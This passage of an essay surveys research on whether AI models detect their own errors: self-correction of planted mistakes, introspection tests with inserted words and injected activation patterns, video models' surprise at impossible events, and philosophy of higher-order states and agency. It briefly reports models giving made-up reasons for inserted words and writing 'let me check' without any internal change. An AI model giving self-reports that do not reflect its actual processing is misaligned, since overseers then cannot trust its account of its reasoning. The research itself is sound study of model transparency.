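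It also matters that the researchers asked the model to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors appeared to come from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after an error was often enough to start a correction. The paper connects the failure to training data. In several collections of example answers that developers use for training, the median answer contains no phrase that marks a correction. A model can therefore fail the expectation test even if it has what it needs to detect an error, because the test requires the model to use it.

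Language models sometimes correct themselves unprompted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. Every model recovered from some of the mistakes, though nearly all did worse than they did without them. One model wrote that "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%" and recalculated. It had found a conflict between a line of its reasoning and the question, which was still in its input.

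Other corrections never appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with models trained to reason at length before answering. On school mathematics problems, one group of models reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the planted error in the written reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. For example, the reasoning might state that 6 × 7 = 48 while the final answer depends on 42. The paper rejects the explanations that the models had memorised the answers or were ignoring the written reasoning. A different model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in these problems and 81.9% in a second set.

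To find out whether a model has revised an internal state, researchers have to examine and change its activations rather than rely on its text. If a model can correct a state without correcting what it has written, a wrong line doesn't show that the state is still wrong. The model may also write "wait, let me check" without any internal change.

### Words the model did not choose

A user or developer can write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model continue from there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used such inserted text to study whether models can tell what they intended to write.

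Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say the word. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident. It could have worked this out just by rereading the conversation, since "bread" doesn't suit the sentence.

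To test this, Lindsey added an activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations for the sentence, before the point where the word was inserted. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model's responses less often described the inserted word as unintended, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for having thought of it. Lindsey also added patterns for unrelated words to control for the effect of intervening at all. Adding the matching pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect.

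This resembles the check on the cart's Kalman filter, in which the sensor reading stayed the same and the prediction changed. Here the inserted word stayed the same, and changing the model's earlier internal state changed its verdict. The model therefore compares the word with something it computed earlier, in addition to whatever it gets from rereading. However, it detects a mismatch between its plan and its output, not a mistake about the world.

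Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began the model's answer with "Haggis is". When they asked afterwards whether someone had written the start of its answer, the model gave "yes" a probability between 56% and 99% across five subjects. They then replaced its stored activations for the original request with those for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four subjects and to 16% for the fifth. The replacement worked even when made just before the model gave its verdict, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to report the result.

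They also found a signal that works without any question. Let H be the entropy of the model's prediction, or its expected surprise, and let S be the surprise of the token that actually arrives. In an experiment that varied this token while keeping the earlier text fixed, the change in entropy from one prediction to the next, ΔH, followed approximately the rule

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The number a measures how sensitive the model is to excess surprise. Suppose H is 2, S is 3, a is 0.4 and β is 0. The token is 50% more surprising than expected, so the entropy of the next prediction rises by 20%, to 2.4. β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in conversations, where the model became more certain even when a token was no less surprising than expected.

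The model's activations also track this surprise. When Asvin G. and Lindsey shifted them towards the pattern for high surprise, the next prediction became less certain, and shifting them towards low surprise made it more certain. This meets the expectation test in a modest way, because the trained network registers how wrong its own prediction was and uses the result. But the model revises only its confidence about the next words. A reader who sees an unexpected word may likewise become less sure how the sentence will end without knowing which earlier assumption was wrong.

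A surprising token does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake, either. If a model gives each number on a fair die a probability of one sixth, every outcome is fairly surprising even though the prediction is perfect. The rule therefore uses the difference between S and H.

In another experiment, models had to detect a change to their activations when no odd word had appeared. Lindsey told them that an experimenter might inject a "thought", then added the activation pattern for a concept. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could give the concept away. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

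*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability in other models to two groups of internal features. One group produces a default answer that nothing was detected. The other responds to injected patterns and suppresses the first. Before the later stages of training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The fully trained model made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of the injections at one setting. Removing a learned tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the rate of false reports to 7.3%.

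An injected thought about bread is out of place but not false, so detecting it is not quite detecting a misrepresentation. In this experiment the model only has to report the thought, not correct it. The experiment with inserted words is better evidence for the expectation test, because the model's answer there depends on whether a later input fits an earlier state. Models may also react to inserted text without mentioning it. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report that models often drift back to their usual behaviour after an insertion without saying that the text wasn't theirs.

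### Impossible events on video

Video models seem well suited to the expectation test, because many of them predict what will happen next. Meta's V-JEPA learns by filling in missing parts of videos. One network, the encoder, turns the video into an internal description, and another predicts the description of a missing part rather than its individual pixels.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They used pairs of videos that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one video but not in the other. V-JEPA used the earlier frames to predict the encoder's description of the later ones. The researchers called the distance between the predicted and actual descriptions surprise, and took the video with more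 surprise to be the impossible one. This choice was correct for 98%, 66% and 62% of pairs in three sets of tests, while untrained networks did little better than chance. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result for each kind of event.

V-JEPA makes the prediction and describes what happened, but the researchers' program subtracts one from the other, adds up the differences and picks a video. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes the same procedure for a related model, with 57.8% of pairs correct. Training uses a similar difference to adjust the weights, but in these tests the network never receives the difference, so it has no effect on what the network does. In infant studies, researchers time how long a baby looks at an impossible event, so they are measuring the baby's own behavior. V-JEPA therefore fails the strict expectation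 test in these experiments, even when its error is largest for the impossible video.

A model's prediction error can fall after an unexpected event even if the model has not detected the error. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) tested models that predict the results of actions. The tests either moved an object instantly to another place or changed a colour. In one simple environment, the error of a model called Fork-JEPA was 7.5 times as large for the impossible jump as for the colour change, compared with 1.3 times for an earlier model. The error then fell as new frames arrived. Each prediction starts from recent frames, and these now showed the object in its new place, so the predictions would have improved with or without error detection.

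Engineers could connect the error to the rest of the system, so that a large error made the system look again or change its estimate of where the object was. This would help only if the error were a good sign of an impossible event, and several studies cast doubt on that. In a demonstration from *IntPhys 2* (2025), V-JEPA's error was no larger for the impossible video than for the possible one at the moment when a hidden ball should have reappeared. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that the patterns of error in possible and impossible videos were so similar that small random differences could decide which had the higher average. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures the error only where and when the violation is visible, because an average over a whole video mixes the impossible event with everything else in the scene.

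The clearest test is in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026). They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling, so each movement was possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher average error |
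|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Stopping |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Stopping |

V-JEPA 2, a later version, had a higher error whenever the ball stopped, so its error depended on the ball's movement and not on whether the event was physically possible. Someone who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model recognises impossible events. Hristov and colleagues also classified videos as impossible if the model's error exceeded a fixed threshold. This rule was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

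V-JEPA 2 may still contain some information about physics. On a different set of videos, a probe trained on its activations distinguished possible from impossible events with a modest 58% accuracy. This result shows why researchers need to test separately for information about physics and for error detection.

### Representing one's own states

When Gemma rejects its own answer, it may be representing its own state as wrong. Philosophers call a representation of another representation a higher-order representation. For example, if one state in a model represents Sydney as the capital, a higher-order state might represent the first state as unreliable. Patrick Butlin has examined whether language models have such states, which could explain how the models describe and predict their own behaviour. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Butlin argues that there is prima facie but inconclusive evidence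 that they do.

The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. They describe it as an assessment of how well an answer fits a question. This could be a judgement about the model's own state or about Sydney and Australia, like the judgement the model makes when it marks someone else's answer. Activations at the same line break also predicted whether the model would correct wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, which fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

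*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes the same difficulty in animals. If we train a creature to make a sound when it sees red, it may be responding to a red apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. We may not be able to tell which from its behaviour. The essay adds that the problem is partly conceptual, because a single representation might represent both the apple and the experience.

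Some theories would more readily accept the model's signal as higher-order. Megan Peters and Hojjat Azimi Asrari (also summarised by Sprevak and Fallon) hold that when the brain estimates how likely it is to have perceived something correctly, that estimate is a higher-order representation. By analogy, a language model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right might be one too.

The inserted-word experiment is harder to explain without higher-order states, because the conversation stayed the same and only the model's earlier activations changed. But the pattern for "bread" might just have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so that the word no longer looked out of place. Lindsey requires a model's report to come from an internal representation of its own state, and acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

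The expectation test doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because a system can detect an error without representing it. If Butlin's evidence became conclusive, it would establish a further ability that a Kalman filter can pass the test without having.

### Belief, agency and consciousness

A model that changes its answer for the capital of Australia from "Sydney" to "Canberra" may not have changed a belief. Someone who learned that Canberra is the capital would also change their mind about where Australia's parliament is. The experiments on self-correction tested only the corrected answer, so they don't show whether the model's related answers change too. They also don't show that the model has the stable dispositions to act that Goldstein and Levinstein think belief requires.

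Agency requires a different kind of coherence. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea notes that philosophers who explain agency by patterns in behaviour get this coherence automatically, because behaviour that kept undermining itself would show no goals. Those who believe in real inner representations usually identify them one at a time, so nothing guarantees that a system's goals and plans fit together. Shea argues that these philosophers should also require an agent to have ways to keep its representations consistent and to avoid undermining its own actions.

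Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and who has to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way. Someone who piled up a plate, put everything back to impress the others and then started again would achieve neither. Shea thinks the need for such mechanisms grows as a system gets better at working out how to reach its goals, because it then has more ways to undermine its own efforts. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often incoherent too.

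A software agent could pass the expectation test and still lack coherent goals. It might rewrite a program to make it faster, then rewrite it to make it easier to read, then make it faster again. It could correctly predict the result of every test it ran, be ready to correct itself if a prediction failed, and represent the program accurately, yet make no overall progress. Checking states against one another, which Bielecka and Miłkowski recommend for finding errors, would help only if the agent also checked its goals. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, takes AI systems as the main case and thinks that engineers who want to build agents will have to provide this kind of coherence through design or training.

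Some theories of consciousness require error detection. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) discusses the global neuronal workspace theory, on which a conscious system makes information available to many of its processes at once. The theory also requires the system to examine its own states, detect its errors, keep track of what it does and doesn't know, and report all this to itself. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* considers a requirement from higher-order theories, that a system monitor its perceptual representations and distinguish reliable ones from noise. The signals in Gemma and Llama are relevant to both requirements, but each covers only a small part of what these theories require.

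Even a model that could monitor its own states much better might not settle the question. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova describes a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour. She argues that this account leaves out what is essential to introspection, and that it is unclear what we could learn from such an ability about a model's other cognitive abilities or about consciousness. Her criticism applies more strongly to the expectation test, which doesn't require a system to represent its own states.
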